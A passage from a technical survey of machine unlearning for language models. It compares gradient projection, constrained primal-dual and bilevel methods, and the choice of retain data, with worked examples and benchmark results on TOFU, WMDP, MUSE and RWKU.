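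| | SimNPO | 9.0 / 44.9 | 13.3 / 53.5 | 12.9 / 56.9 |

With SimNPO on biosecurity, the weighted sum left MMLU at about chance level. SAGO brought it to within 2.4 points of the original model's score, but accuracy on the dangerous questions also rose by about two points. Projection alone produced nearly all of the MMLU gain, and SAGO added one point. The differences were smaller on cybersecurity, where the weighted sum had done less damage. With SimNPO, MMLU was 51.4% with the weighted sum, 57.9% with projection and 58.3% with SAGO.

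The results on RWKU are weaker. The best model kept only two thirds of the original score on neighbouring knowledge. RWKU's neighbour probes test the facts closest to the target, where conflict should be worst. With gradient ascent and NPO, SAGO kept much more than projection did, but it also forgot less. With SimNPO, the score on the targets rose from 9.0 under the weighted sum to 12.9 under SAGO, which contradicts Xiao and colleagues' statement that SAGO strictly dominates earlier results on RWKU.

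In one comparison by Xiao and colleagues, most of the gain in MMLU came from rebalancing the losses, although they conclude that reshaping the gradients matters more. With gradient ascent on biosecurity, MMLU rose from 25.1% to 51.0% with projection over the whole model at once, to 53.0% with projection by module, and to 54.1% with SAGO. Projecting over the whole model and then adding g_r gives g_f + (1 + κ)g_r, which is g_f + 1.4g_r in the two-parameter example. This is a weighted sum whose retain weight changes at every step, so the rise to 51.0% came from rebalancing. Xiao and colleagues also varied the loss weights only to match forgetting between methods, so a better-tuned weighted sum might close some of the gap.

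Comparisons across papers are less reliable. In the same study, NPO with retain training and GRU scored 42.1% on MMLU after biosecurity unlearning. Wang and colleagues reported 50.3% for the same combination, with almost the same accuracy on the biosecurity questions.

### A direction that lowers every loss

GRU keeps the retain loss level to first order, whereas MOLLM, the method of Pan and colleagues, aims to lower three losses at each step. These are a forget loss, a KL term and cross-entropy on the retain set. For each loss's gradient, MOLLM removes the components along the other two gradients, which leaves a vector perpendicular to both. A small step against that vector lowers its own loss and keeps the other two level, so a small step against the average of the three vectors lowers all three losses. MOLLM scales this average to the length of the shortest original gradient.

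With only the example's two gradients, the vectors are (−2.2, 4.4) for forgetting and (1.76, 1.32) for retention. Their average is (−0.22, 2.86), and scaling it to the length of g_r gives about (−0.17, 2.23). Its inner products with g_f and g_r are about 9.4 and 1.9, so both losses fall. The method requires the gradients to be independent, which they are not at the first update because the KL gradient is zero. The formula is undefined there, so the developer has to handle that step separately.

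Pan and colleagues also replace gradient ascent with the bounded loss −log(1 − (1 − ε)p), where p is the probability of a forget token and ε is a small constant. This is nearly the same as Klochkov's forget loss. In an experiment with Llama-3-8B and harmful answers, Pan and colleagues measured the damage with a score they call fluency, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss on retain data. Lower scores are better, and the original model scored 1.75.

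| Method | Harmful answers | Fluency | Updates that conflict with retain cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 5.46% | 1.88 | 0.17% |
| Projected forget gradient only | 3.68% | 4.49 | 63.46% |
| MOLLM | 3.45% | 1.69 | 0% |
| MOLLM with gradient ascent | 3.57% | 4.27 | 0% |
| The same, lower learning rate | 5.14% | 1.92 | 0% |
| Bounded loss, raw forget gradient | 3.38% | 5.08 | 97.10% |

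Projecting only the forget gradient did much more damage than the weighted sum. Pan and colleagues explain that the parameters keep moving, so a direction that was perpendicular to the retain gradients may not stay perpendicular. The fourth row is a more serious problem for this whole family of methods, because fluency was about as bad as with projection alone even though the updates never conflicted with any of the three gradients. Lowering the learning rate fixed most of this but weakened forgetting. Avoiding conflict helped only when the steps were also small or the forget loss was bounded, at least for this model and dataset.

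### Subspaces, spectra and repeated requests

Averaging gradients over a batch can hide conflicts with individual examples, because their gradients partly cancel. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the part of the forget gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by several retain gradients. The resulting step is perpendicular to all of those retain gradients, so to first order it doesn't change any of the corresponding losses. The method then adds a retain gradient from inside the subspace to repair earlier damage.

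It also accounts for Adam's rescaling of the gradient. GRU's projected gradient in the example is (−2.2, 4.4), which is perpendicular to g_r. If Adam halves the second component, the step becomes proportional to (−2.2, 2.2), whose inner product with g_r is −2.2, so the retain loss rises. To avoid this, the developer has to measure angles after the rescaling. With κ = 0.89 instead of 0.4, the projected gradient is about (−1.22, 4.89), which Adam rescales to (−1.22, 2.44), perpendicular to g_r.

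Zhou and colleagues added their projection to eight unlearning methods, on three sizes of Llama model and all three TOFU splits, giving 72 comparisons. They measured privacy, model utility, and extraction strength on the retain and forget sets.

| Measure | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained text | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Forgotten text | 38 | 13 | 21 |
| Privacy | 49 | 0 | 23 |
| Model utility | 62 | 0 | 10 |

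Retention improved in almost all of the 72 comparisons, but forgetting got worse in 21. At least one measure got worse in 43, so the trade-off often remained. When one method was used to unlearn the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the projection raised MMLU accuracy from 25.5% to 55.0%, but it also raised accuracy on the dangerous questions from 24.6% to 38.2%, most of the way back to the original 44.5%.

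The two additions to GRU help modestly. With SimNPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, allowing for Adam lowered extraction strength on the forget set from 0.21 to 0.17 and raised it on the retain set from 0.76 to 0.78. On a 1-billion-parameter model, a one-dimensional subspace worked about as well as a 32-dimensional one. Both reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.28 to 0.12, with utility at 0.59 and 0.60. An optional part of the method also appears to have a sign error. It keeps components of the forget gradient that oppose the retain gradient, on the grounds that they lower the retain loss, but under the paper's update rule they would raise it.

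Bai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning*, look for signs of conflict using only the combined gradient. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into simple components, each with a strength called its singular value. The method drops the weakest components and updates the weights with the rest. Bai and colleagues prove that if a component is weak even though the forget and retain gradients are strong in its direction, the two gradients must oppose each other in that direction.

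The same idea works for single parameters. In the example, the plain sum is (−1, 5), and its first entry is small because −3 and 2 nearly cancel. Dropping that entry gives (0, 5), which raises the cosine with g_r from 0.26 to 0.45 and lowers the inner product with g_f from 23 to 20. Dropping small entries misses some conflicts. If the first entries were −3 and 0.1, they would still conflict, but the method would keep their sum, −2.9, because it is large in magnitude.

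On TOFU, Bai and colleagues added the method to the best baseline in each of two groups. The average of the utility and forgetting scores rose in five of six comparisons, and the mean change across all six was a gain of 0.0125. In the sixth, on the 5% split, the average fell from 0.839 to 0.834 because utility dropped from 0.752 to 0.728. The gains are small, but the method needs only the combined gradient, whereas projection needs a separate gradient for each loss.

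*MAAT* (2026) applies projection to adapters and combines it with a KL retain term. It defines g_f as the gradient of the ordinary cross-entropy, so the gradients conflict when their inner product is positive.

*Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) addresses unlearning requests that arrive one after another, where a later request might undo an earlier one. For each layer, its method, COP, stores the main directions of the inputs that past forget sets produced and projects later updates away from them. This protects earlier forgetting because changing a layer's weight matrix W by ΔW changes its output for an input x by ΔWx, which is zero when every row of ΔW is perpendicular to x. COP still relies on a retain loss with weight λ to preserve general knowledge.

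### How far the guarantees hold

All these guarantees about the retain loss are first-order, so they ignore its curvature. Zhou and colleagues show that a projected step of length s can still raise the retain loss by up to ½Ls², where L is an upper bound on the loss's curvature. Over a total distance D, these increases can total at most ½LDs. Halving the step length and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound, which is consistent with the effect of the lower learning rate in Pan and colleagues' experiment.

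Wang and colleagues prove that a GRU step leaves the retain loss no higher than an unprojected step would, but they assume that the retain loss curves at least sin²φ times as sharply along the raw forget gradient as it does in its most sharply curved direction. This is a strong assumption in the example, where sin²φ is 0.97 and the two curvatures would have to be almost equal. Their proof that forgetting converges also assumes that the forget loss has a lower bound, so it does not apply to gradient ascent.

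Noise can hide a conflict. Suppose the gradient over the whole retain set is (2, 1), but the current batch gives (1, 2). The inner product of the batch gradient with g_f = (−3, 4) is 5, so GRU detects no conflict and uses g_f unchanged. That update raises the loss on the full retain set. SAGO has the same problem for each parameter, since noise can flip the sign of a small gradient.

An update that is safe for the retain batch may still harm other knowledge. Suppose some knowledge outside the retain set has the gradient (0, −1). The raw forgetting step raises its loss by 4η, and GRU's projected step raises it by 4.4η, because the correction along g_r increases this loss further. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends critically on the quality of the retain data.

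A model can lose utility even when each step is locally safe and there is no conflict to correct. In Wang and colleagues' experiments on the 5% split of TOFU, adding GRU to gradient difference made no difference when γ was 0.8 or higher. The combined gradient evidently never conflicted with the recent retain gradients, yet utility still fell from 0.63 to 0.55. Curvature, Adam's rescaling and knowledge outside the retain batches could each explain the loss.

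Projection also compares each step with the current retain loss, not the original one, so once a noisy batch or a large step damages the model, the damaged model becomes the new baseline. GRU with a pure forget loss has no term that pulls the retain loss back to its original level. The methods that add a retain gradient at every step can repair some of the damage, but they don't limit how much accumulates.

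## Treating one goal as a constraint on the other

Neither a fixed weight nor projection lets a developer decide in advance how much retained knowledge the model may lose. With a constraint, the developer sets that limit and training looks for a weight that meets it. The question is no longer what λ should be but how high the retain loss may go. The problem becomes to

minimise L_f(θ) subject to L_r(θ) ≤ ε,

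where the retention budget ε is the highest retain loss that the developer will accept.

### How the multiplier sets the weight

The standard way to handle such a constraint is to form the Lagrangian,

L_f(θ) + λ(L_r(θ) − ε), with λ ≥ 0.

Since ε is a constant, the gradient with respect to θ is g_f + λg_r, the same as for a weighted sum. The difference is that λ, now called the multiplier, changes during training. After each step on the parameters, the update is

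λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(L_r − ε)),

where η_λ is the multiplier's own learning rate. The weight on retention rises while the model is over budget and falls while it is under. Suppose ε = 0.10, η_λ = 5 and λ starts at 1.

| Step | Retain loss | Distance from budget | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 | +1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | +0.08 | +0.4 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.1 | 2.3 |

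At the third step the model is within budget, but λ is still more than twice its starting value. If the retain loss stayed at 0.08, λ would take 13 more steps to return to 1. Because λ adds up past violations, it is slow to rise and slow to fall, which can make the two losses oscillate.

### Primal-dual unlearning

Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025) applied this scheme to language models in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*. They argue that it is enough to keep the retain loss at the original model's already low level, because pushing it lower risks overfitting to the retain set and needlessly conflicts with forgetting. They set the budget at ε = (1 + a)L_r(θ0), where a is the fractional increase the developer allows. If the original retain loss is 0.051 and a is 0.1, the budget is about 0.056. Training begins with some passes at a fixed λ, then alternates one gradient step on the parameters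 with one update of λ.

Their forget loss flattens the model's predictions. For each answer token in the forget set, it takes the largest logit, subtracts the average of all the logits, and squares the difference. For example, logits of (4, 1, 1) give the first token a probability of 0.91, and the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4. The loss reaches its minimum of zero when all logits are equal, whereas gradient ascent has no such stopping point. Cross-entropy training towards uniform probabilities also flattens the predictions, but its gradient almost vanishes as they approach uniform. At that point, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gradient of the squared difference on the top logit is about 64,000 times as large.

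The table gives results for the 10% split of TOFU. Each cell shows model utility, then "forget success", which combines the probability of the forgotten answers, their ROUGE score and the truth ratio. Forget success is higher when the model has forgotten more.

| Model | Original | Retrained | Gradient difference | NPO | Primal-dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.595 / 0.194 | 0.590 / 0.691 | 0.434 / 0.616 | 0.475 / 0.672 | 0.602 / 0.740 |
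| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.660 / 0.083 | 0.645 / 0.694 | 0.529 / 0.583 | 0.514 / 0.676 | 0.680 / 0.914 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.628 / 0.013 | 0.649 / 0.693 | 0.626 / 0 | 0.652 / 0.739 | 0.725 / 0.960 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.638 / 0.034 | 0.642 / 0.670 | 0.461 / 0 | 0.543 / 0.744 | 0.602 / 0.933 |

Utility holds up well, although the baselines all used an untuned λ = 1. But on the three larger models, forget success is far above the retrained model's, so by that standard the method over-forgets. This is because the method trains the model to assign every token equal probability, which retraining does not do. A language model judge rated the primal-dual models' fluency between 7.3 and 8.0 out of 10, against 9.7 or more for the retrained models. Entesari and colleagues attribute the lower scores to incoherent answers about the forgotten authors.

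The method did worse on the MUSE news articles. With Llama-2-7B, the score on questions about kept articles fell from 0.555 to 0.397, the lowest of five unlearning methods. With Llama-2-13B, gradient difference did slightly better than the method on both kept articles (0.488 against 0.452) and forgotten ones (0.287 against 0.289, where lower is better). The budget limits the cross-entropy on retain text, and a model can lose the ability to answer questions about a text while still predicting it fairly well. The algorithm also does not check that the final model is within budget.

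### A budget for each step

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, limit the damage of each step instead of the total. They choose the update direction d that solves

maximise g_f · d − ½|d|² subject to g_r · d ≥ −ε_t.

The first term rewards forgetting, the second keeps the step short, and the constraint lets the retain loss rise by at most ηε_t, to first order. With a multiplier λ for the constraint, the solution is d = g_f + λg_r, where

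λ = max(0, (−g_f · g_r − ε_t)/|g_r|²).

If ε_t is zero, this is the projection used in GRU. Zhou, Yu and colleagues call it unilateral gradient surgery because it alters only the forget gradient. A positive ε_t removes only part of the conflict. In the previous section's example, with g_f = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 1), a tolerance of 1 gives λ = 0.2 and d = (−2.6, 4.2), so the retain loss rises by η. A tolerance of 2 or more leaves the forget gradient unchanged. The tolerance matters most when the gradients point in opposite directions, because plain projection then stops the model from changing.

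*GUARD* (2025) derives a similar multiplier, which grows with the inner product of two average gradients of the ordinary training loss, one on the forget set and one on the retain set. The method gives less weight to the forget examples that cause the conflict, instead of correcting the combined update.

Over a whole run, the retain loss can rise by roughly the sum of ηε_t. With η = 0.0001 and ε_t = 1, a thousand steps can raise it by about 0.1, ignoring curvature.

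Computing the multiplier exactly requires a separate gradient for each loss. Zhou, Yu and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the retain loss changed in the last step, then raising λ if the loss rose faster than the tolerance allows and lowering λ otherwise. They made an image classifier forget one of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 dataset and averaged four measures of forgetting and accuracy. The weighted sum scored 96.6, exact surgery 98.1 and the approximation 98.4, compared with 98.7 for a retrained model. The approximation took 17% longer than the weighted sum, while exact surgery took 76% longer. All of their experiments used image models.

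### Forgetting first

A retention budget puts retention first, as Xiao and colleagues do with SAGO. Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, take the opposite view. Developers usually unlearn because the law or safety requires it, they argue, so incomplete removal is unacceptable and retention should use whatever capacity is left. They state this as a problem with two levels:

minimise L_r(θ) over all θ that minimise L_f(θ).

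Reisizadeh and colleagues use a retain loss of (θ − 2)² and a forget loss of |θ − 1| + |θ + 1| to show that the constrained problem differs from minimising a weighted sum. Every θ from −1 to 1 minimises the forget loss, and θ = 1 has the lowest retain loss of these. Adding the forget loss to the retain loss with any weight of 1 or more also gives exactly θ = 1, so the example shows only that the weight must be large enough.

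Their algorithm doesn't solve the inner problem before moving to the outer one. At every step, it removes from the retain gradient the part that lies along the forget gradient, then adds what remains to the forget gradient:

u = γg_f + g_r − [(g_f · g_r)/|g_f|²] g_f.

With γ = 1, the example gives u = (−3, 4) + (1.76, 1.32) = (−1.24, 5.32). To first order, the forget loss falls by 25η, the same as it would without a retain loss, and the retain loss falls by 2.84η. If the forget gradient were ten times as long, the retain loss would rise by about 15η.

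The experiments mostly used NPO as the forget loss. On the 10% split of TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the method raised forget quality from 0.08 under ordinary NPO to 0.91, and utility from 0.51 to 0.55. On the MUSE news articles, the score on forgotten articles fell from 43.9 under NPO to 29.0, near the retrained model's 33.1. The score on kept articles rose from 37.5 to 46.7, compared with 55.2 before unlearning. With the forget and retain losses that Li and colleagues published alongside WMDP, biosecurity accuracy fell from 31.2% to 26.9%, and the MMLU score barely changed.

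Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that the forget gradient shrinks towards zero on average if both losses and their gradients are bounded. As with the proof by Bu and colleagues, a zero gradient need not mean that the loss has reached a minimum. The NPO loss has no minimum, because it keeps falling as the forgotten answer's probability approaches zero, and softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. The formulation also calls for the lowest possible forget loss, which even a retrained model wouldn't have, while the legal argument only justifies requiring enough forgetting.

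### Forgetting up to a threshold

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, turn "enough" into a constraint:

minimise L_r(θ) subject to CE(forget set; θ) ≥ α.

SAUL's developers criticize other methods for never switching forgetting off. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) likewise finds that current unlearning objectives have no explicit stopping criterion. In SAUL, a multiplier weights the forget loss and falls whenever the forget cross-entropy is above α. Once the multiplier reaches zero, the algorithm skips the forgetting step and trains only on the retain set until the cross-entropy drops below α again.

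SAUL also computes the forget gradient at slightly shifted parameters, chosen to make the forgotten text as easy as possible to recover, so the threshold has to hold for nearby models too. It computes the retain gradient at the nearby parameters with the highest retain loss. Each goal has its own AdamW state so that large forget gradients don't shrink the retention steps.

On the 1% split of TOFU, Choi and colleagues tuned most methods to a ROUGE score of about 0.03 on forgotten answers. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each answer matched the reference. The retention score below is the harmonic mean of the percentages of answers judged correct for kept authors, real authors and world facts.

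| Version of SAUL | Retention score | Real authors alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| No threshold, ordinary forget loss | 61.2 | 47.6 |
| No threshold, shifted forget loss | 57.3 | 41.4 |
| Threshold, ordinary forget loss | 66.0 | 56.2 |
| Threshold, shifted forget loss | 72.8 | 71.4 |

The threshold helps most with real authors, whom the model isn't trained on during unlearning. For kept authors, the full method scored 68.3%, compared with 65.0% without the threshold. Choi and colleagues also added the threshold to three other methods, which raised those methods' retention scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

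The method of Reisizadeh and colleagues had a retention score of 71.4 in the same comparison, but the model still correctly answered 36% of the questions it was meant to forget. When the questions were paraphrased, it answered 49% correctly, compared with 50% for the original model and 1.5% for SAUL. This is a serious weakness in a method that puts forgetting first, particularly as Choi and colleagues had reproduced its published forget quality. Forget quality is based on the truth ratio, which compares probabilities, and evidently these can match a retrained model's while the model still gives the right answer.

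SAUL's standard for sufficient forgetting is severe, however. In tests by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, a retrained model had a ROUGE score of 0.41 on the same split, far above 0.03, and gave the tokens of forgotten answers an average probability of 0.166, equivalent to a cross-entropy of about 1.8. Choi and colleagues set the threshold, α, to 10, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000 per token. The threshold also has to be found by search, and its scale depends on the forget loss. It was 0.0015 on WMDP and 55 on the Harry Potter books.

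SAUL's advantage nearly disappeared on WMDP and the Harry Potter books. At similar levels of forgetting on WMDP, its MMLU accuracy was 54.2%, compared with 54.0% for the method of Reisizadeh and colleagues. On the Harry Potter books, SAUL scored 48.3 on the material to be kept and the other method scored 48.4, though SAUL forgot more.

### Repairing before forgetting

BLADE, the method of Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, again uses a retention budget and adds a repair stage before every forgetting step. They reason that forgetting is inherently destructive. A two-level method typically takes several inner steps for each outer one, so forgetting in the inner loop would let damage build up before an outer step could counter it. This argument concerns nested loops, so it doesn't apply to the algorithm of Reisizadeh and colleagues, which includes the retain gradient in every step.

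BLADE trains only LoRA adapters and repeats four operations:

1. It takes several quick gradient steps on the retain loss alone.
2. It measures the forget loss, which pushes each token's prediction towards a uniform distribution but stops once the entropy, a measure of how spread out the prediction is, passes a set fraction of its maximum.
3. It takes one slower step on the Lagrangian plus a penalty, (ρ/2) max(0, L_r − ε)², using a fresh retain batch.
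4. It raises λ by ρ times any excess over the budget. When the model is under budget, it lowers λ at a small fraction of that rate.

The last rule lowers λ more slowly than it raises it. If the fraction were a tenth, the third step in the first example would lower λ from 2.4 to 2.39 instead of 2.3. This damps the swings that a symmetric update can cause, but it also keeps protecting retention long after a single bad batch.

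Toufikuzzaman and colleagues ran the rival methods themselves. The table gives model utility and ROUGE on forgotten answers for the 10% split of TOFU with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. For the two parts of MUSE, it gives scores on questions about forgotten and kept text.

| Model | TOFU, forgotten | TOFU, utility | Books, forgotten | Books, kept | News, forgotten | News, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
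| Retrained | 0.379 | 0.591 | 0.303 | 0.687 | 0.324 | 0.552 |
| Forget-first, two-level | 0.253 | 0.089 | 0.175 | 0.547 | 0.302 | 0.274 |
| Primal-dual | 0.065 | 0.592 | 0.139 | 0.372 | 0.525 | 0.508 |
| BLADE | 0.039 | 0.593 | 0.089 | 0.638 | 0.545 | 0.490 |

BLADE clearly leads on the book data. On TOFU, it matches primal-dual unlearning on utility and scores better only because it exceeds the retrained model's forgetting by more. On the news data, both methods with a retention budget leave much more of the knowledge they were meant to remove than retraining does. The budget may be part of the reason, because the articles to forget and the articles to keep come from the same source and share much of their vocabulary.

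BLADE was more stable than primal-dual unlearning with larger forget sets and repeated requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combined forgetting and retention on the news data into one score. BLADE's score stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 when they quadrupled the forget set or made four unlearning requests in a row. The score for primal-dual unlearning fell from 0.58 to 0.005 with the larger forget set and to 0.02 after the second request. BLADE is still vulnerable to an attacker who can fine-tune the model on the forgotten data.

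The forget-first method scored much lower here than in its published results. Reisizadeh and colleagues reported a utility of 0.55 on the same TOFU split and 0.467 on the kept news articles, compared with 0.089 and 0.274 here. Differences in tuning may explain the gap. If they do, the ranking of these methods may depend as much on who tuned them as on which goal they put first.

The ablation on the Harry Potter books gives only weak support for repairing first. The combined score was 0.823 for the full method and 0.819 without the repair steps, which is less than the variation between random seeds. Putting forgetting in the inner loop lowered the combined score to 0.506 because the model forgot too little. The repeated violations had driven λ so high that it blocked forgetting. The score on kept text was 0.651, almost the same as the full method's 0.658.

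Changing other parts of BLADE lowered the score far more. It fell to 0.459 with all parameters trained instead of adapters, to 0.233 without the multiplier and the penalty, to 0.160 with gradient ascent as the forget loss, and to zero with the primal-dual forget loss. The evidence is therefore stronger for a forget loss that stops by itself and a weight that responds to damage than for any particular order of the two goals.

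### Retain examples close to the forget set

A single retention budget treats all retain data alike, although forgetting most harms knowledge near the target. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into adjacent examples, closely related to the forget set, and remote ones. If a classifier trained on 20 broad image categories must forget one subclass, the rest of that category is adjacent and the other 19 categories are remote. If the target were Carmen Montenegro, other historical novelists would be adjacent.

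The first phase raises cross-entropy on the forget examples while using a multiplier and a squared penalty to keep the loss on remote retain examples at its original value. Because this constraint is an equality, it penalises decreases in the retain loss as well as increases. Cheng and colleagues leave adjacent examples out of this phase because the gradients from those examples conflict with forgetting. They report that performance on adjacent examples typically falls, even though performance on remote examples is maintained.

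The second phase trains on the adjacent examples to restore the model's performance on them. It projects their gradient so that each step is perpendicular to the gradients of both the forget loss and the remote retain loss. Ordinary projection kept the average forget loss level, as intended, but the model classified more and more of the forgotten images correctly. For example, two forgotten images might each have a loss of 4, so the model gets both wrong. If the losses become 0 and 8, the average is still 4, but the model now classifies the first image correctly.

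Cheng and colleagues therefore also keep the distribution of losses from changing. They sort the forget losses from the end of the first phase, sort the current ones, and compare the two lists entry by entry with the Wasserstein-2 distance, the square root of the average squared difference. If two losses change from (4, 4) to (0, 8), the distance is 4, although the average is unchanged. They mix the square of this distance into the forget loss that the projection protects. SAUL's threshold also applies to an average, so it can miss the same kind of change.

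### What a retention budget guarantees

The theory behind the multiplier depends on strong duality, meaning that the constrained problem's best value equals the best bound the Lagrangian can give. Entesari and colleagues prove this for losses that are convex in the model's predictions, provided that the set of possible models is convex and at least one model is strictly within budget. The original model is strictly within budget whenever a is positive. The models that a network with finitely many parameters can represent don't form a convex set, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that duality may then fail. They expect large networks to be flexible enough for it to hold approximately.

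The Lagrangian method would fail on the three models from the discussion of fixed weights. Their (forget, retain) losses were (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6), and no weight selected the third. With a retention budget of 0.7, the third model is the best choice, because the first is over budget and the second has forgotten less. But the Lagrangian is lowest for the first model when the multiplier λ is below 1 and for the second when λ is above 1. λ would rise while the first model was selected and fall while the second was, so training would alternate between a ruined model and one that had forgotten nothing.

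A squared penalty like BLADE's can fix this. With ρ = 20 and λ = 0, the totals are 0.9, 1 and 0.6, so the third model has the lowest total. Training moves in small steps and never compares whole models this way, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues observed recurring swings in the retain loss under primal-dual unlearning. The delay in the multiplier could cause those swings even where duality holds.

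Keeping the retain loss within its limit may still not protect everything in the retain set, because the limit applies to an average. If the average loss over 199 authors is 0.051 and the limit is 10% higher, the whole allowed increase can fall on one author. That author's loss could rise to about 1.07, which lowers the typical probability of a correct token from 0.95 to 0.34. When Choi and colleagues ran primal-dual unlearning on the 1% split of TOFU, the share of correct answers about the authors to be kept fell from 90.0% to 60.4%.

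The budget applies only to the retain set. In that run, the share of correct answers about real authors fell from 81.4% to 62.0%, while the share about world facts hardly changed. A developer could give each kind of knowledge its own budget and multiplier, but only if the retain set contains examples of it.

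## How the coverage of retain data decides what survives

Every retain loss, whatever its weight or limit, acts only on the examples in the retain set, which in practice are a small sample of what the model should keep. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* says the complete set is often unavailable because of storage, privacy and access constraints, and uses a mixture of general text and data close to the forget set instead. *CURaTE* (2026) lists retain sets of 150 to 3,800 examples on four benchmarks.

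The choice of retain examples matters because forget examples don't show where forgetting should stop. Suppose every forget example concerns the Challenger disaster, and the word "Challenger" never appears in the retain set. A model can reach a low loss on both sets by failing only on questions about the disaster, or by failing on any question that contains "Challenger". A retain question about Challenger's first flight would rule out the second solution. Peleg and colleagues therefore argue that the retain set defines the effective forget set.

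### Kinds of neighbour

Researchers usually combine general data with a neighbour set, which contains retain examples that resemble the forget set and so seem most likely to be forgotten. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, distinguish three kinds of neighbour. Suppose the forget set contains the question "When was J. K. Rowling born?"

| Kind of retain data | What it shares with the forget set | Example |
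|---|---|---|
| Entity neighbour | A close link to the target | What was Emma Watson's first lead role? |
| Domain neighbour | The target's profession or field | On which river did Mark Twain work as a steamboat pilot? |
| Syntactic neighbour | The form of the question | When was Nelson Mandela born? |
| General knowledge | Nothing in particular | In what year was Julius Caesar assassinated? |

In TOFU, the other 199 authors are domain neighbours of Carmen Montenegro. She has no entity neighbours, because the benchmark defines no links between its invented authors. RWKU's neighbour probes are mostly about people and works linked to the target.

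### Questions with the same form

Syntactic neighbours were Chang and Lee's addition. They built them in four steps:

1. GPT-4o replaces the names, dates and titles in each forget question with a placeholder, which gives "When was X born?"
2. The researchers compare all pairs of masked questions and group the similar ones, keeping groups of at least three.
3. They fill each group's template with people or things from outside the other sets.
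4. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly before unlearning.

The similarity of two masked questions is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other and n is the length of the longer one. Questions count as similar at 0.75 or above and as different at 0.4 or below. "When was X born?" and "Where was X born?" are two edits apart, so their similarity is 0.88. "When was X born?" and "When did X die?" have a similarity of 0.56. The measure depends on spelling as much as on grammar. To separate the three kinds of neighbour, Chang and Lee used only entity and domain neighbours whose questions differed in form from the forget questions.

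They then made an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model forget ten famous people, using four forget losses and no retain loss. The losses were gradient ascent, NPO, one that trained the model to say it doesn't know, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained it to prefer such a refusal to its original answer. They tuned all four to a similar degree of forgetting. The table shows how much of its original score each neighbour set lost.

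| Forget loss | Entity | Domain | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42% | 43% | 51% |
| NPO | 43% | 43% | 52% |
| "I don't know" | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| DPO | 76% | 70% | 82% |

Syntactic neighbours lost the most in every row, although the other two sets also had large losses. Chang and Lee report the same pattern on TOFU, but in their appendix, domain neighbours lost more than syntactic neighbours under gradient ascent (42% versus 35%), DPO (55% versus 42%) and "I don't know" training, and the two sets tied under NPO. Each of these sets had only 34 questions.

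It is also unclear whether the form of the question itself matters, because questions that share the template "When was X born?" also ask for the same kind of fact. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the syntactic neighbours still lost between 2 and 9 percentage points more than questions of a different form. The paraphrases no longer share the original wording, which suggests that forgetting spreads partly between questions about the same kind of fact.

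Another of their tests filled the templates with companies, products and creative works instead of people. Gradient ascent cut the score by 84% for companies and by 51% for people, though the score for companies should have fallen less if closeness to the target mattered most. This result needs checking, because the paper reports identical scores for gradient ascent and NPO in all four non-human categories, which looks like a copying error.

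### Each kind as the retain set

Chang and Lee next used each neighbour set as the retain set, with either a cross-entropy or a KL retain term. The table shows the share of the original score that remained, averaged over the four forget losses.

| Retain data | Retain loss | Entity | Domain | Syntactic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 42% | 43% | 34% |
| Entity | Cross-entropy | 50% | 50% | 39% |
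| Domain | Cross-entropy | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| Syntactic | Cross-entropy | 46% | 50% | 53% |
| Entity | KL | 40% | 38% | 33% |
| Domain | KL | 41% | 38% | 36% |
| Syntactic | KL | 46% | 46% | 42% |

Syntactic neighbours were the best retain data for questions of their own kind, and with KL they were the best for all three kinds. With cross-entropy, entity neighbours protected entity questions slightly better than syntactic neighbours did. Domain neighbours, the kind TOFU supplies, were not the best retain data even for domain questions. With KL, entity and domain neighbours did no better overall than no retain data. That may be because the researchers tuned every run to forget roughly the same amount, so a retain loss that slowed forgetting could lead to longer or faster training.

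The advantage on syntactic questions may be overstated. Chang and Lee describe no split between training and test questions within a neighbour set, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. The syntactic set was also the largest, with 212 questions compared with 182 and 150 in the other two. The advantage is also an average, and it did not hold for NPO with cross-entropy, where the score on syntactic questions was 0.374 after training on syntactic neighbours and 0.409 after training on domain neighbours, although the second model had also forgotten less.

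### Direct, indirect and mixed neighbours

*Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta, 2026) divides neighbours differently. A direct neighbour is anything that the target's Wikipedia page links to, such as Florence for the historian Benedetto Varchi, who was born there. Chang and Lee accepted only people as entity neighbours and required links in both directions, which would exclude Florence. An indirect neighbour has the same profession as the target, so it is the same as a domain neighbour.

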